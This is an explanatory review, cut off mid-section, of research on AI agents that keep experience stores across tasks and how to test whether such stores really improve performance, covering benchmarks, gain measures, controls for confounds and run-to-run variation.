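# Do AI agents improve by storing their own experience? Evidence and test design

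## What an experience store is and what improvement across episodes means

An experience store is a collection of files or a database where an AI agent keeps material from finished tasks to consult on later ones. An agent here means a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a database connection, and surrounding software that carries out a task in several steps. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, stay fixed. So if the agent improves from one month to the next with the same model, the improvement comes either from what the store adds to the agent's prompt or from something unrelated to learning, and the main difficulty in this subject is telling which.

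Developers build experience stores because a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. An agent that worked out yesterday how a website's search form behaves has to work it out again today. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' repeated errors to this lack of carryover in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory. The older remedy is to train the model further on its own experience, but that is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it if the model's owner keeps the weights private. Storing experience as text in a file avoids both problems, and a person can read the file and delete entries that are wrong.

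### The loop, on one small case

Suppose a small shop has an undocumented order database, and the staff put questions to an agent that can query it. Someone asks for March's revenue. The agent lists the tables, finds one with a column of amounts, adds up the March rows and answers 44 million dollars. This is far too high because the amounts are in cents and the table includes canceled orders, which have the status code 9.

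That single attempt, which started with an empty conversation, is an episode. Its trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did, which Luo and colleagues write as a sequence of observations and actions, $\langle (o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_T,a_T)\rangle$. Without a store, the trajectory is lost when the episode ends, and the agent will repeat the mistake when somebody asks about April.

When an agent has a store, feedback follows the episode. An accountant might type in the right figure, or an automatic checker might return only the word "wrong". If there is no outside signal, a language model judges whether the trajectory looks like a success. The software then saves to the store either the trajectory itself or a lesson that a model has drawn from it, such as "amounts are in cents; leave out status 9".

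The next question is which region earned the most in April. The software searches the store for relevant entries. Usually, it converts the question and every entry into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then picks the entries closest to the question. If the store is small, the software can skip the search and use every entry. It adds the selected entries to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts, so the agent now has the note about cents when it acts.

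Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, set out this loop formally, for a sequence of tasks $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a store $M_t$ that contains whatever the agent has accumulated before task $t$:

$$R_t = R(M_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = F\big(C(x_t, R_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t)$$

Here $R$ searches the store, $C$ builds the prompt from the task and the search results, and $F$ is the frozen language model, which produces the output $\hat{y}_t$. The update rule $U$ then adds a new entry $m_t$, made from the task, the output and the feedback. The model, search, prompt-building and update rule are the same at task 500 as at task 1. Only the store $M$ changes, and it can affect the agent only through text in the prompt. A correct lesson therefore doesn't help unless the search retrieves it. If the search retrieves a false lesson, it can influence the agent as strongly as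 a true one.

An experience store can easily pick up false lessons. If the checker in the shop returned only "wrong", the model that writes the note would have to guess why. It might decide that the agent used the wrong date column. That note would look sensible but would mislead the agent on the April query.

Agents also correct themselves within an episode, which is different from improving across episodes. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, treat the growing conversation as temporary state that the agent discards when the task ends. They use "self-improvement" only for changes that last beyond the task. They write an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An experience store changes the memory part of $\Sigma$ and leaves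 $\theta$ unchanged.

Researchers run the loop either offline or online. Offline, they build the store from a warm-up set of episodes, freeze it, and then test the agent. Online, the store starts empty and the agent adds to it while working through a sequence of tasks. One complete pass of this kind is called a run.

### Raw and condensed experience

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the experience an agent can store into two kinds. Raw experience is stored trajectories, including observations, actions and intermediate states, which the agent can imitate directly. Condensed experience is summaries that a model distills from trajectories, such as rules, lessons or workflows. For the shop, the raw version is thirty steps of queries and results, including the exact query that finally worked, and the condensed version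 is the line about cents and status 9.

Storing raw experience keeps every detail, but the record is long and most of it is irrelevant to the next question. Condensing it makes it shorter and may make it apply more widely, but the model that writes the condensed version can draw the wrong lesson.

A simple raw store can work about as well as a more elaborate one. Wei and colleagues built a baseline called ExpRAG, which saves each task with its output and feedback, finds the past tasks most similar to the current one and shows them to the model as examples. On their single-turn tests, mostly exam questions and mathematics problems, ExpRAG raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.54 to 0.59. Their more elaborate system, in which the agent also prunes and reorganizes its store while it works, reached 0.58.

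Three systems from 2023 supplied most of the ideas that later designs use. In the earliest, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task and, when it failed, wrote a short reflection on what went wrong. It then tried the same task again with the reflection in its prompt. The store usually held one to three reflections. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, adding a written reflection improved accuracy by 8 points more than showing the agent its latest trajectory alone.

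A reflection in that system served only the task it came from. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried experience across tasks. Its agent first practiced on training tasks, with retries, and kept every trajectory. A model then compared failures with successes on the same task, looked for patterns across successes on different tasks, and maintained a list of insights by adding, editing, upvoting and downvoting them. Each new insight started with a count of two and dropped off the list when downvotes brought the count to zero. At test time the agent had one attempt at each unseen task, and its prompt contained the whole list and the successful trajectories most similar to that task.

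The ExpeL store therefore held both raw trajectories and condensed insights, so its designers could test the agent with either half removed. On the Wikipedia questions in HotpotQA, the success rate was 28 percent without a store, 31 percent with trajectories only, 36 percent with insights only and 39 percent with both. On the household chores in ALFWorld, trajectories helped more than insights. The success rate was 40 percent without a store, 50 percent with insights only, 55 percent with trajectories only and 59 percent with both. A possible explanation is that copying a sequence of actions is more useful for chores, while general advice is more useful for research questions.

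In the HotpotQA test, the agent ran on GPT-3.5, but the stronger GPT-4 wrote the insights. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, the score was 32, so 7 of the 11 points gained depended on GPT-4's help and hardly count as the agent learning from its own experience.

The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored programs, which it wrote to play the game Minecraft. When a second copy of the model confirmed that a program had achieved its goal, the agent added it to a skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new goal, the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs. To test the library, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and set it four unseen tasks. With the library, the agent succeeded in all three attempts at each task. Without it, the agent failed one attempt at a diamond pickaxe and succeeded in the rest, but more slowly.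 A golden sword, for example, took 30 rounds of prompting on average instead of 18. The library therefore mostly made the agent faster. AutoGPT, a different agent program, solved none of the four tasks on its own but solved three at least once when given Voyager's library, which suggests that some of the value lay in the stored programs.

### Workflows, lessons and playbooks

Later studies largely use WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working websites, including a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. A program checks whether the agent achieved each task's goal.

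*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) condenses experience into routines called workflows. After each episode, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If the verdict is yes, a model extracts sub-routines that are likely to recur and replaces the particulars with placeholders, so that a search for dry cat food becomes a search for "{product-name}". Each workflow has a description and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. Episodes judged as failures add nothing to the store. The prompt for every later task on a website includes all the workflows for that site, with no search to select among them.

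With GPT-4, this agent solved 35.5 percent of WebArena tasks. BrowserGym, the best earlier agent without human-written knowledge of the sites, solved 23.5 percent, but it also read each page's HTML. When Wang and colleagues restricted BrowserGym to the same input as their own agent, it solved 15.0 percent. The gain is therefore 12 or 20.5 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

A much smaller gain for Agent Workflow Memory, from 32.7 to 36.3 percent, is also cited. It comes from *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team that reran the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gain was probably smaller because the newer model already knew much of what a workflow teaches, such as how to use a search box. Lack of headroom, the distance between the score without a store and the highest possible score, can hardly explain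 it, since two thirds of the tasks were still unsolved. The follow-up's own system, which stored skills as programs and kept only those that worked in a trial execution, reached 40.4 percent.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes: it learns from failures as well as successes, and it retrieves selectively. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content, closer to advice than to a routine. A model again judges success without seeing the right answer. Entries record strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. For a new task, an embedding search finds the most similar past tasks, and their lessons go into the agent's system instruction, the standing part of the prompt. New entries are added without merging or deleting any.

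Ouyang and colleagues tested whether an agent benefits from storing lessons from its failures as well as its successes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent solved 39.0 percent without a store, 46.5 percent with lessons from successes only, and 49.7 percent with lessons from both. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4 to 42.2, so failures help only if the step that writes to the store is designed to use them. The judge agreed with the true outcome on only 72.7 percent of episodes, but the success rate barely changed in simulations that varied the judge's accuracy between 70 and 90 percent.

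A store that only grows will eventually crowd the prompt. A model can periodically rewrite the whole store to shorten it, but a rewrite can remove too much. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this from a test of an earlier method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through code. At step 60, the store held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and accuracy was 66.7 percent. After one rewrite, the store held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no store.

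The ACE system avoids full rewrites by keeping a playbook of separate short entries, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One model plays three roles in turn. As Generator it attempts the task, as Reflector it extracts lessons from the trajectory, and as Curator it turns the lessons into a few new or revised entries. In the design, ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, and a similarity check removes duplicates. However, *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released ACE code only appends entries, without effective pruning, so its experiments capped the playbook at 100 entries to keep the prompt from growing too long.

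The table shows the results, in percent, that the three systems' designers reported. Each AppWorld figure is the average of four completion rates. FiNER is a test of labeling items in financial documents.

| System and setting | Model | Test | No store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, 2024 | GPT-4 | WebArena, 812 tasks | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, 2025 rerun | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | WebArena, 812 tasks | 32.7 | 36.3 |
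| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena, 684 tasks | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena, 684 tasks | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena, 684 tasks | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| ACE, offline, with correct answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| ACE, online, without correct answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4 | 56.1 |
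| ACE, online, without correct answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | FiNER | 70.7 | 67.3 |

The last row is the most important. On AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran, and the Reflector can use that result even without the correct answers. Labeling a financial document gives no such signal, and on that task the playbook filled up with misleading entries and the score fell. Zhang and colleagues report this themselves and conclude that the method depends on the quality of the feedback.

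Different groups have built different experience stores, and their tests of their own designs have mostly shown gains. However, *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found no consistent gain from adding Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank to a stronger agent.

### Three claims that share a name

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different claims about agents like these, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

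The most modest claim is that the agent does better when the same task returns. Testing this requires repeating the same tasks and comparing the agent with one that gets as many attempts but no notes. Reflexion reports this comparison on ALFWorld, and the results support the claim. Such improvement is useful because plenty of office work consists of the same job every Monday. But a store can produce it by holding the answer. If the shop's store contains only the correct March revenue, the agent will answer the March question perfectly but do no better on April's.

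A stronger claim is that the agent does better on new tasks of the same kind. In *ExpeL*, Zhao and colleagues call this "inter-task" learning, and they call improvement over repeated attempts at the same task "intra-task" learning. Most people mean inter-task learning when they say that an agent learns from experience. Showing it requires held-out tasks, meaning test tasks whose trajectories, answers and scores never reach the store. An online run also qualifies if the agent finishes each task and is scored on it before anything from that task enters the store.

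It is hard to decide which tasks count as new. Many WebArena tasks share a template and differ only in the details filled in, so a workflow from one task may solve others from the same template with almost no adaptation. Wang and colleagues recognized this problem and tested Agent Workflow Memory on 197 tasks, one per template. The success rate still rose from 20.5 to 33.2 percent, which is good evidence for learning across templates. But this 12.7-point gain was smaller than the 20.5-point gain over the same baseline on the full benchmark. Tasks that share a template may account for the difference, or 197 tasks may simply supply less experience than 812. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

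Insights can also transfer to a different task. Zhao and colleagues applied ExpeL's insights from HotpotQA to checking factual claims against Wikipedia, and the success rate rose from 63 to 70 percent. GPT-4 had first adapted the insights using a few worked examples of the new task. Without those examples, the success rate was 65 percent.

The most ambitious claim is that the agent becomes better at improving. This requires a better update rule $U$, whereas the other two claims require only a better $M$. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between object-level skills, which act on the task, and meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own configuration and can themselves be improved. Agents that rewrite their own code are meant to improve $U$. Reflexion, ExpeL, Voyager, Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and ACE are not, because their designers fixed the procedure for writing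 entries in advance and it doesn't change during a run. Voyager does build new skills on earlier ones, and Agent Workflow Memory uses "find a place by its name" as a step in "get the zip code of a place", but these additions enrich $M$ and leave $U$ unchanged.

Even a steep rise in score cannot establish this claim. Suppose the shop's agent has revised its own instructions for writing notes. To test whether the revision helped, we can start two copies of the agent with empty stores on a second undocumented database, one with the old instructions and one with the new. Both copies get the same number of practice episodes. We then measure each copy's gain, which is its score with the store minus its score on the same tasks without it. If the new instructions produce the larger gain on this database and again on a third and fourth, the agent has become better at improving. Equal gains would mean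 that it has at most become better at working with databases.

### Other reasons for a rising score

Say the agent answers 60 percent of its first fifty questions correctly and 75 percent of the next fifty. Learning would produce that. So would any of these:

- Language models vary in what they produce from the same input, so two runs of an identical agent can differ by several points through luck.
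- The later questions may happen to be easier than the earlier ones.
- Extra text in a prompt can change how a model behaves even when the text contains no lesson.
- An agent that gets several attempts at a task will sometimes succeed on a later one without having learned anything from the first.
- Judging, reflecting and writing notes all use additional computation, which might have helped just as much if the agent had spent it on the task directly.
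- The answer to a test question, or its score, may have found its way into the store before the test.

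## Comparing an agent with and without its store

A rising or falling score over a sequence of tasks is weak evidence for or against learning, because the tasks differ in difficulty. In *Measure Learning at Steady State*, Bajaj (2026) asked an agent 174 questions about a database of Formula 1 races in a single conversation, so that everything it had found out about the database stayed in view. Running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent answered 22 of the first 40 questions correctly and 13 of the last 40. Bajaj also ran the same model with a fresh conversation for every question, and its count fell too, from 19 to 11. The last questions were harder, and the agent with a history did slightly better on both the first 40 and the last 40.

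The basic test therefore runs the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with its store on and once with it off. Task difficulty and the ability the model already had from training are the same in both runs, so neither can explain a difference in scores. If we only compared the scores of different agents, a strong model that learns nothing would look better than a weak one that learns a lot.

### Gain and normalized gain

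For each task $t$, the gain is the difference between two scores:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}$$

Averaging $g_t$ over all tasks gives the agent's gain, but the results for each task are also worth keeping. If an agent goes from 40 to 55 correct answers out of 100, it may have solved 15 new tasks and lost none, or it may have solved 35 new tasks and failed 20 that it used to get right. Some of those 20 failures will be due to chance, but if many of them recur when the test is repeated, the store contains something harmful that its designers could look for.

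A raw gain of 0.15 is hard to compare across agents, since an agent that already scores 0.90 cannot gain that much. Normalized gain divides by the headroom:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with}} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without its store and 0.55 with it, and the highest possible score is 1.0. The gain is 0.15 and the headroom is 0.60, so the normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and traces it to education research, where Richard Hake applied it in a 1998 survey of six thousand physics students.

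The ratio becomes unreliable when the headroom is small. An agent that improves from 0.90 to 0.93 has a normalized gain of 0.30, which is higher than in the example above even though the raw gain is only a fifth as large. If it instead falls from 0.90 to 0.80, its normalized gain is −1.0. Anyone who reports a normalized gain should include the two averages next to it.

### Making sure the store is really off

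If the agent without a store can still see part of an earlier conversation, it isn't really a no-store agent. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts every episode in a fresh session. It tests personal assistants in 26 scenarios with 204 episodes in all. In a typical scenario, the agent receives a preference, a procedure or a correction in an early episode and must use that information in a later one without being given it again. The later episode runs twice with the same prompt, tools, grader and random seed, but in one run the software blocks access to everything the agent saved in earlier episodes.

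Each scenario also has a "cold" episode, which measures how well the agent performs before it has any experience. Xue and colleagues don't use the cold score as their baseline. It comes from a different task than the later test, so comparing the two would bring back the problem of unequal difficulty.

All seven models tested with an agent framework called Hermes scored higher with the store on, by between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was held fixed and the framework varied, a framework called Agent-Zero scored 0.08 lower with its store on. The gains with Hermes show only that saved information reaches later sessions, because the designers wrote the later episodes so that an agent without the information would have to guess. In six of the 26 scenarios, the designers also put the necessary reference into the store, so those scenarios test whether the agent looks things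 up and don't involve experience.

### Scoring during the stream, afterwards, or at intervals

Researchers time the test in three ways. The one that takes the least computation is to score each task in an online run before the agent learns from it. Wei and colleagues turn existing datasets into streams of tasks for such runs and tell the agent after each answer whether it was right. The average score combines early tasks, when the store was almost empty, with late ones, and it also depends on how repetitive the stream is. In their results, the advantage of their most elaborate system over a baseline agent tended to be larger on datasets with more similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

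The second way to make the comparison is an offline test on held-out tasks, as in ExpeL. This directly measures whether the stored experience helps with new tasks, but only at one point in time.

The third way is to repeat the held-out test on snapshots of the store. Because the store is data, a researcher can copy it after 50, 100 and 150 tasks and test the agent with each copy on the same held-out tasks. The researcher then discards whatever the agent wrote during the test, so the original run continues unaffected. Studies of human learning have to compare different groups of people instead, because a student learns from taking an exam, and no one can undo that learning or remove what she learned earlier in the year.

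Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, ran several kinds of store through both the first and the third procedure. They write the held-out score of a snapshot as

$$H(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Acc}(x_i^{\text{test}}; M_\tau)$$

where $M_\tau$ is the store at step $\tau$, $N$ is the number of held-out tasks and Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fitting a straight line through $H$ over the whole run gives a trend. If the agent is accumulating something reusable, the line should slope upward.

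The two procedures can give very different results. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the small model Qwen3-8B on APIBench, a test of writing correct calls to software tools. G-Memory is a store that arranges experience in a graph.

| Store | During the stream (911 tasks) | Final store, held-out (120 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| G-Memory | 80.8 | 67.5 |
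| ExpeL, one attempt per task | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts per task | 82.0 | 73.3 |

G-Memory gained 16.3 points during the stream and nothing on held-out tasks. There were only 120 held-out tasks, so each score in the right-hand column has a margin of error of about 8 points. Small differences there mean little, but a gain of 16 points would have been visible. Dong and colleagues conclude that the stores helped on the observed stream but supplied little that carries over to unseen tasks. The held-out tasks came from a different part of the dataset than the stream, which may explain some of the gap. On several datasets, a snapshot of the store from the middle of the run outscored the final version, which suggests that later entries had crowded out or overwritten useful ones.

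Snapshots also make it possible to go back to old tasks. Dong and colleagues call the result backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT}(k) = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-k}\Big[\text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+k}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_\tau)\Big]$$

The formula averages the change when the agent repeats each task with the store as it stood $k$ tasks later. At $k=1$, the store has just been updated with that same task and feedback on the answer, so one would expect a large improvement, but it was often less than 5 points and sometimes negative.

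Their measure of forgetting is more doubtful. For each task, it takes the best result from any snapshot up to $k$ tasks later and subtracts the result from the last of those snapshots. If an agent solves a task half the time whatever is in its store, its best result over two snapshots will average 0.75 and its last result 0.50, so the measure will average 0.25 even though the agent has forgotten nothing. Over five snapshots, it will average 0.47. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally grew with $k$, but they ran the models at settings where answers vary from one attempt to the next, so this effect probably explains part of that growth.

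### Continual Learning Bench

The most thorough comparison so far of agents with and without a store is Asawa and colleagues' benchmark of 301 tasks in six domains. The tasks in each domain form a sequence with a hidden structure that the agent can work out only by doing them.

| Domain | Sequence | What experience can teach | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the code is and which test commands work | The code library, after bug 9 |
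| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent | More transmitters appear after scans 30 and 60 |
| Epidemiology | 20 patient datasets | Which traits predict survival from a fictional disease | The study and its column names, every 4 datasets |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and quirks | The database itself, after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent, four times |
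| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates shared across products and cities | Which store's sales are visible |

Each domain had to meet three criteria. First, initial scores had to be well below the maximum, and the missing knowledge had to be something that training on public data could not supply. Second, the tasks had to share a structure that the agent could discover and use. Third, earlier tasks had to produce observations, such as error messages or test results, that were informative about later ones. Two or three experts then checked whether each domain was realistic and whether experience should help.

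Asawa and colleagues argue that these criteria rule out stringing together questions from existing benchmarks, because those questions were deliberately written to be independent. Evo-Memory builds its tests this way, and its finding that gains depend on how similar the tasks are supports the objection. The software domain used by Asawa and colleagues is open to a different objection, because its bugs come from two public code libraries, tablib and tenacity, which current models may well have seen in training.

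The database domain is similar to the shop in the previous section. It has 150,000 Amazon products in three categories, with abbreviated column names and prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, and a wrong one scores zero. After question 20, the designers migrate the database. Among other changes, they add a new price column but leave the old one in place with outdated prices, so an agent that relies on its notes will keep using the old column.

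Claude Code, a coding agent, had the largest gain in this domain. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 22.05 points over the 40 questions with its history (0.551 per question) and 8.20 without it (0.205 per question). The maximum per question is 1.0, so the normalized gain is 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6 percent.

The next table gives each system's average over all six domains. In "full context", the agent keeps its whole conversation from one task to the next, which is the simplest way to store raw experience. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 is a commercial-style memory layer that extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and Codex is another coding agent.

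| System | Model | Gain in the paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard (%) | Cost of a run (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
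| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 15.5 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 3.6 | 15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full context had the highest normalized gain. ACE, the playbook system, achieved a third of that gain at twice the cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE and the notepad, but with GPT-5.4 the Mem0 store matched full context at the same price.

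The averages don't show how widely the gains differ between domains. Calculated from the published results for each domain, the winner's normalized gain is 71 percent in sales forecasting, 23 to 25 percent in database questions, radio monitoring and software repair, 7 percent in epidemiology and 3 percent in poker. Sales forecasting therefore accounts for almost half of the total. In that domain, the agent can also save files in a workspace that persists from one forecast to the next, so part of the gain may come from the workspace rather than the store under test.

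Epidemiology shows how a small headroom can distort an average. GPT-5.4 with a notepad lost 0.9 points there, over 20 datasets. Because the headroom was only 1.9 points, that loss counts as −48 percent. It lowers the system's average from 19 percent over the other five domains to 7.8 percent over all six. The leaderboard's figure for the same system is twice as high, probably because it scales epidemiology differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest raw gain of all in epidemiology but also the lowest score. It did very poorly without the notes, which left plenty of room to gain.

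Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with its store, except Codex, which they ran once in most domains. They ran the no-store baseline only once, reasoning that task order cannot affect an agent that remembers nothing. That is correct, but the agent's score can still vary by chance between runs. In software repair, the five GPT-5.4 systems had baselines between 8.1 and 10.0 points on the same 19 bugs, though some of that spread may come from differences in the surrounding software. With their stores, ACE scored higher than Mem0 on these bugs, but ACE has the smaller gain only because its single baseline run was better. The published margins of error for gain do not include this uncertainty in the baseline.

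### Stability and plasticity

An agent can gain by adapting quickly to whatever is in front of it, or by carrying knowledge across a change. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues split each sequence at its changes. Let $B$ be the first task of each stretch, where the agent has only older experience to go on, and $W$ all the other tasks. With $f_B$ and $f_W$ for their shares of the sequence, the normalized gain is the sum of a stability term and a plasticity term:

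$$\hat g = f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{with}} - \bar r_B^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}} + f_W\,\frac{\bar r_W^{\text{with}} - \bar r_W^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}$$

A negative stability term means the agent misapplied old lessons right after a change, even if it recovered later. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest stability term, while full context and Claude Code gained mostly through plasticity. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability. In one failure that Asawa and colleagues describe, an agent decided from a single round of feedback that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales for five years. One round later, it concluded the opposite and forecast growth of 16 percent a year.

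The split is a good idea, but it depends on very few tasks. In the database domain, only questions 1 and 21 start a stretch, and the store is still empty at question 1. The stability term for that domain therefore depends on question 21 alone, repeated over five runs.

### Newer models and other streams

On November 25, 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the twelve systems in the table. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Routed Continual Learning*. They ran Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash five times each on the six domains shuffled together with 97 customer-service conversations from a bank.

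In this mixed stream, full context lost nearly all its benefit. Its average normalized gain over the same models without a store was 0.015, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with the shared history than without it. When a model first sorted the tasks into groups and kept a separate history for each, the gain rose to 0.222. It reached 0.280 when the model could also choose among five kinds of store. Irrelevant history is a likely cause of the loss, but limited capacity may be another. The shared history was limited to 100,000 tokens and dropped its oldest messages when full, whereas each group had its own 100,000 tokens. Either way, the strong results for full context in the original benchmark apply to agents that do one kind of work at a time.

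These numbers are also not directly comparable with the originals, because Philip and colleagues changed two domains. They wiped the sales workspace between forecasts. In software repair, they stopped the agent from seeing later fixes and the tests that would grade its work, both of which were visible in the released version.

The length of the stream also matters. Bajaj objects that 40 database questions are too few, and that one gain figure combines quantities that can move in opposite directions. In the Formula 1 test, the agent with a history needed 0.95 queries per question over the last 40 questions, compared with 4.6 to 5.6 in three runs without one. Over all 174 questions, the agent with a history got 74 right instead of 65 to 67, but it cost $9.92 instead of about $4.50 because the model had to read an ever longer conversation. So the store made the agent use far fewer queries, perhaps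 made it slightly more accurate, and doubled its cost. Bajaj ran the agent with a history only once per model, which is too little to be sure about the accuracy, but the difference in queries is far larger than the spread among the three baseline runs. Continual Learning Bench's database domain combines correctness and saved queries in one reward, so its gain doesn't show how much each contributed, and the reward doesn't include cost.

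### What the comparison cannot exclude

The on/off comparison rules out only one of the other causes of a rising score listed in the previous section, differences in task difficulty. Switching a store off also removes the added text, the extra computation and, with some designs, the extra attempts. On APIBench, allowing ExpeL three tries per task instead of one raised its gain during the stream from 6.1 to 17.5 points. Separating these effects from learning requires a filler control, which puts irrelevant text of the same length into the prompt, and a retry control, which allows the same number of attempts without a store. Leaked answers and luck could also still explain a higher score.

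A gain also doesn't show how the store produced it. In PAST-Bench, Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both gained 0.13 with the same model. Hermes improved in all four of the benchmark's skill areas, while nanobot gained mostly in one, replacing outdated information, and got worse at reusing procedures. Xue and colleagues also checked the logs for signs that each agent had saved the relevant item and later read it. Nanobot scored 0.57 on this check and Hermes scored 0.64. Xue and colleagues describe their on/off design as a strong control but don't call it causal proof. For a stronger test, they suggest deleting or corrupting one saved item and measuring how the agent's behavior changes.

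## Run-to-run variation and the order of tasks

Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks rarely end with the same score, even when the agent has no store. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 software repairs of SWE-Bench Verified, ten times for each of twelve configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, didn't help, because tiny rounding differences can still change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a task from the web framework Django and then phrased its plan slightly differently. One run searched a single file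 and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

An accident like this affects the score on one task if the agent has no store, but an agent with a store may write it down and read it again on every later task.

### How a store carries an accident forward

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of run-to-run variation. Its agents write programs that control simulated robots, and they keep useful code and notes in a library. In one experiment the agents practiced without an outside judge, so each had to build its own check for success. One agent calibrated its check on 16 episodes. Only three of them were failures, and in all three nothing had moved. The check then reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91 percent of them. The agent had saved the calibration result as a fact, which carried over to every later session. This run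 scored 4.6 percent, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty check scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

One bad calibration caused hundreds of failures here, so those failures are not hundreds of independent pieces of evidence about the agent. The same problem affects any run with a store. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that chance produces in the outcome of a single task, $N$ the number of tasks in the run, and $\rho$ the average correlation between the outcomes of two tasks. The variance of the run's average score is then

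$$\text{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

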